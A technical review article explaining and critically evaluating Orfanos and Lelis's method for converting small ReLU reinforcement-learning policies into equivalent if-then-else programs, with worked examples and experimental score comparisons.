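# Orfanos and Lelis on translating ReLU networks into programmatic policies

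## Programmatic policies and the problem of learning them

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023), of the University of Alberta, described a way to rewrite a small neural network as an ordinary computer program that behaves identically. The networks control things such as a simulated robot or a swinging pendulum. Researchers in one branch of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, had been building special algorithms to find such programs, and Orfanos and Lelis offered their method as a shortcut.

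Cart-pole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. At each step the agent observes a state, which here consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then chooses an action, the push, and receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each step the pole stays up. A policy is the function that gives the agent's action for each state it observes. "If the pole leans right, push right" is a crude policy. Learning means finding a policy with a high return, which is the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … of the rewards over an episode. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less.

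In most current work the policy is a neural network, and this report deals with ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant called the bias to get a total, z. It then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −3, and a bias of 0.5, z is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second input is 0 instead, z is 2.5 and the neuron outputs 2.5.

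Actor-critic algorithms train two models together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much more reward the agent can expect from its current state. If the critic estimated 20 points for a state and the actor's action led to 25, training makes that action more likely in future. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

A decision tree is another way to write a function. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf, which holds the answer. Each test in an axis-aligned tree compares one input with a threshold, as in "angle ≤ 0.05", while each test in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as in "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity ≤ 0". The oblique test can detect when a pole leans slightly left but is swinging fast to the right, which a single threshold on the angle cannot do.

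Such a tree is already a program, with an "if" for each test. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a grammar that defines which programs one can write. Orfanos and Lelis use a DSL with only three rules.

A program, E, is either a linear formula, C, or a test, B, that selects between two smaller programs. A linear formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A test checks whether a sum of the same kind is zero or less. One program in this language is "If angle + 0.5 × angular velocity ≤ 0, push with force 10 × angle, else push with force 12 × angle". The grammar has no loops, so a program cannot repeat an action until something happens. A variant of the language replaces the linear formulas with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, a standard method for holding a quantity at a target. A PID controller adds up corrections for the present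 error, the error accumulated over recent steps and how fast the reading is changing. A heater that gives out more heat the further the room is below its setting uses the first correction.

### What researchers want from programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gave the field its name, usually shortened to PIRL. Verma and colleagues hoped that people could read policies written as programs and use existing software verification tools to prove properties of them.

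Their best example controls the accelerator of a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The car supplies 29 sensor readings, and the program uses two of them. A PID controller targets an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 everywhere else. Anyone who knows what a PID controller is can see that the program makes the car go slightly faster in the middle of the track.

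Verma and colleagues also used the program's text to prove a smoothness property. If the differences between the last few engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They knew of no tool that could check the corresponding neural network in a reasonable time, since it had three layers of 600 neurons each. They also proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but conceded that this bound has little use in the TORCS simulator, which clips the commands anyway.

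In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) cared more about proving properties of policies than about making them readable. One of their decision trees plays a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. Because the ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, "the paddle never misses" can be written as a finite formula made of linear inequalities, and a solver can search for a counterexample. The solver found a starting position from which the player loses, which play-testing might never have turned up. Making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault. But a policy that is easy to verify can still be tedious to read. Bastani and colleagues count a tree as relatively small if it has fewer than 1,000 nodes, and a tree of several hundred nodes is manageable for a solver but long for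 a human reader.

### Why programs are hard to learn

Neural networks learn by following a gradient. For every weight, the algorithm works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected return. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that raises the return, and repeats. The method depends on small changes to the weights having small, measurable effects.

An if-then-else test gives a gradient-based algorithm no useful slope to follow. Suppose an agent has recorded a thousand states, and its program is "if angle ≤ c, push left, else push right". If c rises by a tiny amount and none of the recorded angles lies between the old threshold and the new one, the program does exactly what it did before, and the measured slope is zero. If c keeps rising, at some point one state flips from a full push right to a full push left. The slope never indicates which way to move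 c. The structure of the program is even harder to learn this way, because a program can have two branches or three but nothing in between.

The obvious alternative is to search by writing candidate programs, running them, and keeping the best. Verma and colleagues tried this on two TORCS tracks. On the easier one, a search guided only by reward produced a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap, about twice as long as the program from their own method. On the harder track, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

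### Oracles, and one method without them

Most PIRL methods therefore first train a neural policy as usual, called the oracle, and then look for a program that imitates it. Imitation is much easier than learning from reward, because the oracle supplies a correct action for every state, whereas reward often arrives late and doesn't show which action earned it. However, a program that imitates the oracle imperfectly drifts into states the oracle never visited, for which it has no examples. The usual solution is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the program, records the states it reaches, looks up what the oracle would have done in each, and fits the program again on the enlarged set. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, none of their programs completed a lap on either track.

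VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, fits axis-aligned trees to the oracle's actions in this way. It gives extra weight to states where a mistake could lose more return, measured as the oracle's expected return from a state minus the return after the worst action there. A state where a pole is about to fall therefore counts for more than one where it is upright. The resulting trees are about a tenth the size of those from plain DAgger.

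Verma and colleagues introduced NDPS (neurally directed program search) along with PIRL. The user supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts the program's general form. For TORCS, the sketch was a set of PID controllers with conditions for switching between them. NDPS lists program templates with blanks for the constants, starting with shorter ones. It fills the blanks by Bayesian optimisation, a technique for tuning numbers when each trial takes a lot of computation. It then keeps the program that comes closest to the oracle and searches that program's neighbours.

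PROPEL tries to keep the oracle close to what programs can express. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) describe how the algorithm starts from the current program π, trains a neural correction f so that the agent acts on π(s) + f(s), finds the program that best imitates this sum, and repeats. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two versions, one that searches a program language as NDPS does and one that fits trees as VIPER does.

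Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, dropped the oracle. Their method, π-PRL, replaces the hard choice between two branches C and E with a blend, σ(B)·C + (1 − σ(B))·E, where σ is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This gives every constant a gradient, and a similar blend over the rules of the grammar gives the program's structure one too, so ordinary policy-gradient training can optimize the reward directly. At the end, the algorithm picks the most likely structure and tunes its constants again. The drawback is that the agent has to evaluate all the blended alternatives at every step during training. Qiu and Zhu's bound on that work grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and their experiments stopped at depth six.

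Qiu and Zhu objected to oracles because neural policies and programs occupy very different spaces, so a program that imitates a network tends to perform worse than the network. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, calls this problem the representation gap, meaning the loss that arises when the program language cannot express what the oracle does. Suppose the oracle for cart-pole has in effect learned the test "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity ≤ 0", whose boundary is a slanted line on a graph of angle against angular velocity. An axis-aligned tree can cut the graph only vertically and horizontally, so it has to approximate the line with a staircase. Adding steps makes the approximation closer but never exact. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) likewise criticizes VIPER because a tree that approximates the expert badly also performs badly.

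The size of the gap in practice is harder to determine. On the easier TORCS track, the neural oracle lapped in 54 seconds and the NDPS program in 62. On the harder track, the times were 1 minute 50 and 2 minutes 39. Part of the difference may come from the representation gap, but the search may also have missed a faster program that the sketch allowed, and the lap times alone don't show how much each contributed. Bastani and colleagues found that the tree scored as well as the network on each of their three tasks, so the gap depends on the task and the language. Orfanos also objects that an imitator minimises its disagreement with the oracle instead of maximising reward, which would be a problem even if the gap were zero.

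### The claim

Spyros Orfanos wrote that thesis for his master's degree at Alberta under Levi Lelis, a professor of computing science there. According to Underline's profile *Levi Lelis*, Lelis aims to develop "algorithms to generate knowledge that people can understand", such as strategies that could go into manuals that teach people to solve new problems.

The paper and the thesis present the same central result. The thesis repeats the main experiments on control problems with more training runs and adds tests on other kinds of problems. The translation procedure is called RES (ReLU Synthesizer) in the paper and OTR in the thesis.

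Orfanos and Lelis claim that finding a program requires no special algorithm if the language contains only if-then-else, linear formulas of the inputs and PID operations. One can train a small ReLU actor with a standard actor-critic algorithm and translate it into a program, because a ReLU network computes a linear formula of its inputs once the set of active neurons is fixed. The critic can be any size, since it is never translated.

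If this is right, the approach avoids most of the problems of the earlier methods. The network and the program are the same function, so there is no oracle to imitate and no representation gap. Training optimizes the reward. The policy stays a network until training ends, so the agent doesn't have to evaluate a whole tree at every step, which π-PRL requires.

The condition still excludes programs with loops. RES cannot produce them, whereas NDPS and PROPEL could in principle search languages that include them. The user must also fix the program's size beforehand by choosing the number of neurons, while π-PRL learns the structure along with the constants. RES produces oblique tests, so someone who wants trees that test one input at a time, as VIPER's do, still needs VIPER or a similar method. For richer languages, the search problem is as hard as before, and *Levi H. S. Lelis*, a biography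 from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, lists solving it as the current goal of his work.

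## How a ReLU network becomes an if-then-else program

RES works because a ReLU neuron either outputs 0 (inactive) or passes on its weighted sum z unchanged (active). If we know which neurons are active for a given input, we can delete the inactive ones and treat the active ones as weighted sums. The network then reduces to one linear formula of the inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The activation pattern lists which neurons are active. A program can find this pattern by testing the neurons one at a time, then apply the formula for that pattern.

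In formal notation, the three rules that Orfanos and Lelis use for formulas (C), tests (B) and programs (E) are:

```
C ::= P·X + v
B ::= P·X + v ≤ 0
E ::= C | if B then E else E
```

P·X is the sum of the inputs X weighted by P, v is a constant, and the vertical bar means "or". Each test and formula in a program has its own P and v.

RES builds a program in this language from the weights of a trained network:

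1. Start with the first neuron of the first hidden layer. Its z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so "z ≤ 0" is already a legal test. This test becomes the root of the tree.
2. Create two branches. Where the test is true, the neuron is inactive, so replace its weights and bias with zeros. Where the test is false, keep them.
3. Add the next neuron's test at the end of every branch, split again, and continue until each neuron in the layer has a test.
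4. Move to the next layer. Its neurons add up the previous layer's outputs, not the inputs, so their sums need rewriting. On any one branch, each of those outputs is now either zero or a known formula of the inputs. Substitute the formulas and multiply out, and the result is a weighted sum of the inputs that can serve as a test.
5. Rewrite the output neuron in the same way. Its formula is the leaf of that branch.

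The rewriting in step 4 is a matrix multiplication. If the previous layer's formulas have weights P and constants v, and the new neuron has weights w and bias b, the rewritten sum has weights w·P and the constant w·v + b.

### A network with three hidden neurons

The paper's own example has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one linear output:

```
z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
z₂ =  0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
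z₃ =  1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2
output = −2.0·max(0, z₁) − 2.4·max(0, z₂) + 1.2·max(0, z₃) + 1.4
```

For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is active. The network outputs 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5.

In the program, the tests "z₁ ≤ 0" and "z₂ ≤ 0" are true, so RES has replaced those two neurons with zeros on this branch. The test "z₃ ≤ 0" is false, so the third neuron keeps its formula. The output is then 1.2 × (1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4, or 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. At the chosen input this is 0.6 + 0.06 + 2.84, which is again 3.5.

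One formula in the paper's text has −0.6 as the constant in z₂, but it should be +0.6, as in the matrix calculation beside it. Only +0.6 gives the sum of −0.30. The misprint doesn't affect the output at this input because the second neuron is inactive either way, but with both inputs at 0 it would change the output from 1.4 to 2.84.

Orfanos and Lelis show only the path that this one input takes. Applying the same steps to the other branches gives the whole program:

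```
if −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 ≤ 0 then
    if 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 ≤ 0 then
        if 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 ≤ 0 then 1.4
        else 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84
    else
        if 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 ≤ 0 then −0.48x₁ − 4.8x₂ − 0.04
        else 0.72x₁ − 4.92x₂ + 1.4
else
    if 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 ≤ 0 then
        if 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 ≤ 0 then 5.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ + 2.2
        else 6.6x₁ + 1.48x₂ + 3.64
    else
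        if 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 ≤ 0 then 4.92x₁ − 3.2x₂ + 0.76
        else 6.12x₁ − 3.32x₂ + 2.2
```

The program has seven tests but only three different ones, because all three neurons are in the first hidden layer and receive the inputs directly. If the output neuron were instead a hidden neuron in a second layer, its eight formulas would become eight different tests, one for each branch.

### Why the outputs always match

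Orfanos and Lelis prove that the network and the program give the same output for every input. The theorem covers fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The hidden neurons must use ReLU, and the single output neuron must be linear or logistic.

The proof is by induction, showing that the claim holds for the first layer and then that it carries over from each layer to the next. In the first hidden layer, the program's formula for a neuron is the neuron's own sum. If the sum is zero or less, the program takes the branch where RES replaced the formula with zeros, and ReLU also gives 0. If the sum is positive, both the program and ReLU leave it unchanged. The formulas on the chosen branch therefore equal the neurons' outputs.

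Now suppose that the program's formulas for some layer have the same values as that layer's outputs. A neuron in the next layer multiplies those outputs by its weights and adds its bias. The program does the same with its formulas, so it gets the same sum, and the argument about the two branches applies again. RES never replaces the output neuron's formula with zeros, so the leaf equals the network's output.

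A logistic output neuron maps its sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the answer is usually "yes" when that value is above 0.5. This happens exactly when the sum is above zero, so the program can give the same answer as the network by testing whether the sum is above zero at the bottom of each branch.

### How the program grows

Each hidden neuron adds one test to every path and doubles the number of branches, so a network with n hidden neurons becomes a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves. Six neurons give up to 64 leaves. Orfanos and Lelis also trained actors with 32 neurons, and the full program for one of those would have about 4.3 billion leaves.

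This example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. A network with three inputs, one hidden layer of six neurons and one output has 31 parameters: 18 weights and six biases in the hidden layer, and six weights and one bias at the output. Written out as a program, it has 64 leaf formulas, each with three weights and a constant, which makes 256 coefficients in the leaves alone. The program computes the same function as the network but takes up several pages instead of a few lines.

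At least 22 of the tree's 64 leaves are dead code, because no input can produce the test results that lead to them. The tree's 63 tests repeat six different ones, each of which cuts the input space along a flat plane. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula by Zaslavsky for the largest number of pieces that such cuts can make. Six planes in three dimensions make at most 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 = 42 pieces, so inputs can reach at most 42 leaves.

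The three-neuron program above has one such leaf. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the program's eight leaves is unreachable. It is the first leaf, with the constant 1.4, which requires all three neurons to be inactive. Neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive only when x₂ is below about −0.29, but neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive only when x₂ is above about 2.65.

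*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extended exact translation to convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. It also covered other activation functions made of straight pieces. As with RES, the number of nodes in the resulting trees grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Programs that RES cannot produce

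Every ReLU network of the kind described here has an equivalent program, but many programs in the language have no equivalent network, because a ReLU network with a linear output is continuous. A tiny change in its input causes only a tiny change in its output, so the leaves of a RES program have equal values where the program switches between them. In the three-neuron example, the leaves 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84 and 0.72x₁ − 4.92x₂ + 1.4 lie on either side of the test "z₂ ≤ 0". They differ by −2.4 × z₂, which is zero at the switch.

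The grammar does not require the two branches to agree at the switching point. The cart-pole program above pushes with force 10 × angle if angle + 0.5 × angular velocity ≤ 0, and with force 12 × angle otherwise. When the angle is 0.1 and the angular velocity is −0.2, the test is just true and the force is 1.0. If the angular velocity rises even slightly, the force jumps to 1.2. No ReLU network with a linear output can compute this program. The program would need a formula such as 12 × angle + angular velocity after the "else", which also gives 1.0 at the switching point. The output of Verma and colleagues' TORCS program, which switches between two target engine speeds, also jumps.

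A network can approximate a jump with a steep ramp. For example, max(0, 100x) − max(0, 100x − 1) needs only two neurons. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 by x = 0.01 and stays there. For many control tasks a ramp that narrow should work as well as a jump, so the restriction may matter little in practice. But steeper ramps need larger weights, and each ramp adds two tests to every path in the program.

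Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, analysed networks with bounded weights. The analysis uses Radon total variation, which roughly measures how sharply a function bends, summed over all directions. It also corresponds to the smallest overall weight size that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer needs to compute the function. Kumar proved that a tree that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside has infinite Radon total variation. A network with one hidden layer and a bound on this quantity therefore cannot approximate the tree to arbitrary accuracy, however many neurons it has. When Kumar trained networks on a five-dimensional box, a weight-based estimate of this quantity rose from 24.1 with 8 neurons to 374.8 with 256.

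Kumar's trees are axis-aligned and have constants in their leaves, whereas RES produces oblique trees with linear formulas, so the theorem does not determine which programs RES can find. The obstacle in both cases is the jump, but Kumar also showed that it disappears if only the final yes-or-no decision matters. A smooth score can equal 1 everywhere inside the box and fall below 1 outside it, so a cut-off at 1 recovers the box exactly. Likewise, an agent's choice between separate actions such as "left" and "right" can jump even though the network's scores change smoothly.

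*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) relies on such a choice to translate in the opposite direction, from an oblique tree to a ReLU network. The network has one output for each leaf, and the leaf that the tree would reach gets the highest output. After training, the network converts back into a tree. The choice of the highest output can jump as the input changes, so this translation is consistent with the continuity argument.

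### Variants of the method

RES needs only small changes to handle other kinds of network. A Leaky ReLU neuron outputs a small fraction *a* of its sum, instead of 0, when the sum is negative, so on the branch for an inactive neuron, RES multiplies the formula by *a* instead of replacing it with zeros. In a densely connected network, neurons also receive the outputs of layers further back, so RES keeps the earlier formulas and reuses them in each later layer.

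If the agent chooses one of several actions, the network has one output for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest output. The program finds that output by testing whether output 1 minus output 2 is zero or less, then comparing the larger of the two with output 3, and so on. With c actions, this adds c − 1 tests to each path, so the depth becomes n + c − 1. If the agent must set several numbers at once, such as the forces on a robot's joints, each leaf holds one linear formula for each number. Some training algorithms pass the output through a function that keeps it within limits. RES can apply that function to the leaf, although the three-rule grammar does not include it.

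Three further options change what the program looks like:

- **Sparsity.** An oblique test normally uses every input. L1 regularization, a penalty during training on the absolute size of the weights, pushes some weights to exactly zero, and the corresponding inputs drop out of the tests. It works mainly for networks with one hidden layer, because there the network's weights are also the weights in the tests. In a deeper layer, each weight in a test is a sum of several products, and it is zero only if all the products are zero or happen to cancel.
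- **Pruning.** Pruned RES runs the policy, records which branches it reaches, and deletes the rest. A stricter version keeps only the k branches that the policy uses most often. Deleting a leaf that no input can reach changes nothing. Deleting one that merely did not come up can matter, because the program may later meet a state that belonged there. Orfanos warns that the pruned program may send such a state to a leaf with a very different formula. The equivalence theorem therefore no longer covers a pruned program, except for inputs whose branches survive.
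- **PID leaves.** The rule for C becomes θ_P·P + θ_I·I + θ_D·D. Here P, I and D are the three corrections of a PID controller, and I covers the last five states. The network outputs the three sets of multipliers, θ, instead of the action. Each multiplier is therefore a linear formula of the state, whereas earlier PIRL work used fixed numbers. This makes the controllers more flexible, but the action is no longer a linear formula of the inputs, since the program multiplies one formula of the state by another.

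### Earlier translations and what was new

The link between ReLU networks and trees was known before Orfanos and Lelis's paper. Montúfar and colleagues had already used the fact that each linear piece of a ReLU network corresponds to an activation pattern, and concluded that N hidden neurons allow at most 2ᴺ pieces. They counted the pieces to compare the complexity of the functions that deep and shallow networks can compute.

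Orfanos credits Lee and Jaakkola (2019) with connecting ReLU networks to oblique trees in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*. Within one activation pattern, a ReLU network is linear, so its slopes with respect to its inputs do not change. Lee and Jaakkola's models, called locally constant networks, feed these slopes into a second function, which therefore gives one fixed answer for each pattern, just as an ordinary decision tree gives one for each leaf. They proved that locally constant networks and oblique trees can express the same functions, and that M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. But M neurons cannot reproduce every tree of depth M, because so few weights have to determine all the tests.

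These networks are hard to train because an inactive neuron has a slope of zero, which leaves the training algorithm nothing to improve. Lee and Jaakkola began training with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually replaced it with the real one. On a dataset of 41,127 molecules, their trees scored 0.728 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, against 0.636 for the best competing method of training a single tree. Orfanos argues that the gradual replacement does not suit reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps updating its policy as new experience arrives. RES translates the network's output instead of its slopes, so ordinary training is enough, but the leaves then contain linear formulas instead of constants.

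The closest predecessor is the method of Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. It tests the hidden neurons in order and sets the outgoing weights of inactive ones to zero, as RES in effect does. It also deletes any rule whose conditions contradict one another, which removes unreachable leaves without changing the function. Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning by training small networks, with two hidden layers of five neurons each, to steer a simulated sheepdog and then translating them exactly. Ten neurons allow 1,024 activation patterns, but an average of 232 rules remained for collecting sheep and 282 for driving them.

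So exact rules for a trained controller already existed three years before RES. What was new in RES was using the translation to produce programmatic policies, whereas Nguyen and colleagues wanted to explain what a trained network does. Orfanos and Lelis kept the actor small from the start so that the program would be short, then tested the resulting policies against algorithms that PIRL researchers had designed to produce programmatic policies.

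## What the control experiments found

Orfanos and Lelis tested RES on eight simulated control tasks in which an action is one or more real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Walker2D, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer, a robot has to travel forwards. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there.

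The actors had six hidden neurons, so the resulting programs were six tests deep, as deep as those from π-PRL. The critics had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Orfanos and Lelis trained with two standard actor-critic algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy, ran for 3 million steps on BipedalWalker and Swimmer. SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions, ran for 3 million steps on Pendulum and Reacher and 4 million on the other four tasks.

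Every 10,000 steps, Orfanos scored the current policy over 10 episodes. He then ran the best policy from each run for 100 episodes and reported the average. Each reported score is therefore for the best of 300 or 400 candidates, which may be much better than the final policy. Orfanos argues that this is reasonable because people usually fix an interpretable policy before deploying it, so they would choose the best one. The imitation methods also return their best policy.

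The baselines were π-PRL, VIPER, NDPS and LM-VIPER, a version of VIPER with linear formulas in the leaves. Orfanos considered the original NDPS program search too computationally demanding, and instead used DAgger to train π-PRL's differentiable programs to imitate the oracle. The NDPS scores therefore measure imitation in π-PRL's language, not the full method that Verma and colleagues designed.

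Scores are comparable only within a task. On Pendulum, the agent loses points at each step for the rod's angle, its speed and the torque used, so a perfect score would be 0. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code to Control* that Hopper, Walker2D and Ant also reward every step the agent survives. Their Hopper controller scored 1,155 while moving only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps. VIPER's score of 1,165 on Hopper in the 2023 paper may therefore be little more than the reward for staying upright.

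### Scores on the eight tasks

The table gives average scores, and higher is better. The paper used three runs for each method and five for RES. The thesis used ten, except for π-PRL and NDPS, for which it reused the paper's scores from three runs.

| Task | π-PRL | RES, 6 neurons (paper) | RES, 6 neurons (thesis) | Pruned RES, 32 neurons (paper) | Pruned RES, 32 neurons (thesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
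| Reacher | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| Walker2D | 5,178 | 4,797 | 4,829 | 5,238 | 5,339 |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,642 | 3,749 | 3,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 7,741 | 7,317 | 11,428 | 10,308 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,263 | 3,505 | 5,665 | 5,393 |
| Swimmer | 340.3 | 366.3 | 365.9 | 270.7 | 340.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 274.3 | 297.4 | 294.0 | 300.6 | 284.8 |
| Pendulum | −144.7 | −137.1 | −138.3 | −141.9 | −135.0 |

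In Orfanos and Lelis's own scores, six-neuron RES has a better average than π-PRL in five of the eight tasks, not six as they write. They name HalfCheetah and Ant as the exceptions, but π-PRL also wins on Walker2D. The thesis gives the correct count, and RES is ahead on the same five tasks in the ten-run averages.

The number of wins also does not reflect the margins. In the paper, RES's five wins are each by about 5 to 8 percent, but it scores 28 percent below π-PRL on HalfCheetah and 25 percent below it on Ant. In the thesis, the gap on Ant is 38 percent.

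One possible reason is that two programs of the same depth can differ greatly in flexibility. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs and four numbers per action. A network with one hidden layer of six neurons has 178 parameters, which all 64 branches of its program share. A full tree of depth six with separate parameters for every test and leaf would have 7,975. The grammar that Qiu and Zhu published is more restrictive, since only the "else" side of a test can split again, but a program with six tests and seven leaves still has 850. π-PRL can adjust one branch without changing the others, and RES cannot.

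The paper's abstract describes RES's policies as "at least competitive and often far superior" compared with the imitation methods. Six-neuron RES was far ahead of the best imitation method on Hopper (3,715 against 2,052) and HalfCheetah (7,741 against 3,569). But LM-VIPER beat RES on Reacher (−4.2 against −4.8) and narrowly on BipedalWalker (300.9 against 297.4), and both LM-VIPER (4,505) and the NDPS variant (4,875) beat it on Ant. The paper also claims that RES led by a large margin on Walker2D, but LM-VIPER was only 4 percent behind.

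In the thesis, with ten runs, LM-VIPER's average fell from 4,600 to 2,847 on Walker2D and to 278.4 on BipedalWalker, so RES leads on both. RES still loses on Reacher and Ant. The large drop on Walker2D shows how unreliable an average of three runs can be, and π-PRL's scores are still averages of three.

### Longer programs

Orfanos and Lelis also trained actors with 32 neurons and pruned the resulting programs. These programs beat π-PRL on six tasks and trailed it by only 15 points on Ant. Orfanos and Lelis conclude that RES outperforms π-PRL on almost all tasks if it can use longer programs.

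The thesis repeats that conclusion, but its scores support it less well. The longer programs are ahead of π-PRL on Reacher, Walker2D, BipedalWalker and Pendulum, level with it on Swimmer, and behind on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, the average fell from 11,428 to 10,308 and the standard deviation between runs rose from 70 to 1,321, so some of the new runs must have scored much lower than the old ones. The Swimmer score improved, but Orfanos had also changed the learning rate and other training settings for that task, so the extra runs may not be the reason.

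The programs in this comparison also differ greatly in size. A program of depth six has at most 64 branches. Over 100 episodes, the 32-neuron programs in the paper used about 190 branches on Swimmer, 2,000 on HalfCheetah and 5,000 on BipedalWalker. Orfanos and Lelis report depths of 8 to 12 for the pruned programs, but they calculated these as the base-2 logarithm of the number of branches. This gives the minimum depth of a tree with that many branches, so the real programs may be deeper.

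π-PRL's training cost makes programs this long impractical, so the ability to train them is a real advantage of RES. But the 32-neuron scores don't show that RES finds better programs than π-PRL when both have the same number of branches, and the six-neuron scores are mixed.

Neither version of the table includes a full-size neural policy, so the table does not show how much reward the small actors lose. For a rough comparison, the neural policies in Ringer and Tokic's *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) scored 8,898 on HalfCheetah, 3,917 on Walker2D, 355 on Swimmer and −174 on Pendulum. Six-neuron RES scored lower on HalfCheetah and higher on the other three. The training settings differ, and Orfanos chose the best policy from each run, which probably helps RES, but the small actors do not seem to lose much on these tasks. By contrast, when Ringer and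 Tokic fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to their networks' actions, the scores fell to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 on Walker2D.

### Mountain Car

The programs behind these scores are too long to print, but Orfanos and Lelis also trained a few much smaller ones. In Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must build up speed by rolling back and forth. The state is the car's position, x, and its velocity, v. The action is a push between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and the environment clips values outside that range to the nearest limit.

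Orfanos and Lelis trained an actor with one hidden neuron, using an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). RES translated it into this program:

```
if −2.2 − 3.8x + 114.3v ≤ 0 then −6.1
else −102.3 − 169.8x + 5116.5v
```

They then simplified it to:

```
if v ≤ 0 then −1
else 1
```

The simplified program pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving. It scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original program, and a score of 90 counts as solved.

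Orfanos and Lelis justify the simplification by saying that the velocity term dominates because its coefficients are by far the largest. But the term can still be small when the velocity is small, and the velocity passes through zero every time the car turns round. In the original program, the push changes direction at a velocity of about 0.020 + 0.033x, where x is the car's position. The switch comes at 0.02 when x = 0 and at about −0.013 when x = −1.

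The two programs therefore disagree near the turning points. When the car is at x = 0 and rolling right at a speed of 0.01, the original pushes it left and the simplified version pushes it right. When the car is at x = −1 and rolling left at the same speed, the original pushes it right and the simplified version pushes it left. In both cases, the original reverses its push slightly before the car changes direction.

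Dropping the position lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so the scores justify the change even though the algebra alone does not. A later paper, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), also supports the simple rule. It describes a Mountain Car policy produced by SYMPOL, a method that trains trees with one-input tests. That policy also pushes left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. It uses the position mainly to decide how hard to push, which saves effort, and it scored 94.

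The original program's second formula is a steep ramp that takes the push from full left to full right as the velocity rises by 0.0004.

### Pendulum with a PID controller

For Pendulum, Orfanos and Lelis trained a one-neuron actor whose leaves are PID controllers. The state consists of the cosine and sine of the rod's angle ω, measured from upright, and its angular velocity ω̇. The target is [1, 0, 0], which means upright and still. Each of the three PID corrections therefore has three multipliers, one for each part of the state. With the multipliers that both branches share written first, the program is:

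```
torque = p·P + θ·I + d·D
p = [3.15, 3.24, 0.65]
d = [10.94, 11.89, 0.13]

if 7.78 − 15.7·cos ω − 21.7·sin ω − 8.48·ω̇ ≤ 0 then
    θ = [0.12, 0.52, 0.04]
else
    θ = [−0.25 + 0.75·cos ω + 1.04·sin ω + 0.41·ω̇,
         0.52,
         0.10 − 0.13·cos ω − 0.17·sin ω − 0.07·ω̇]
```

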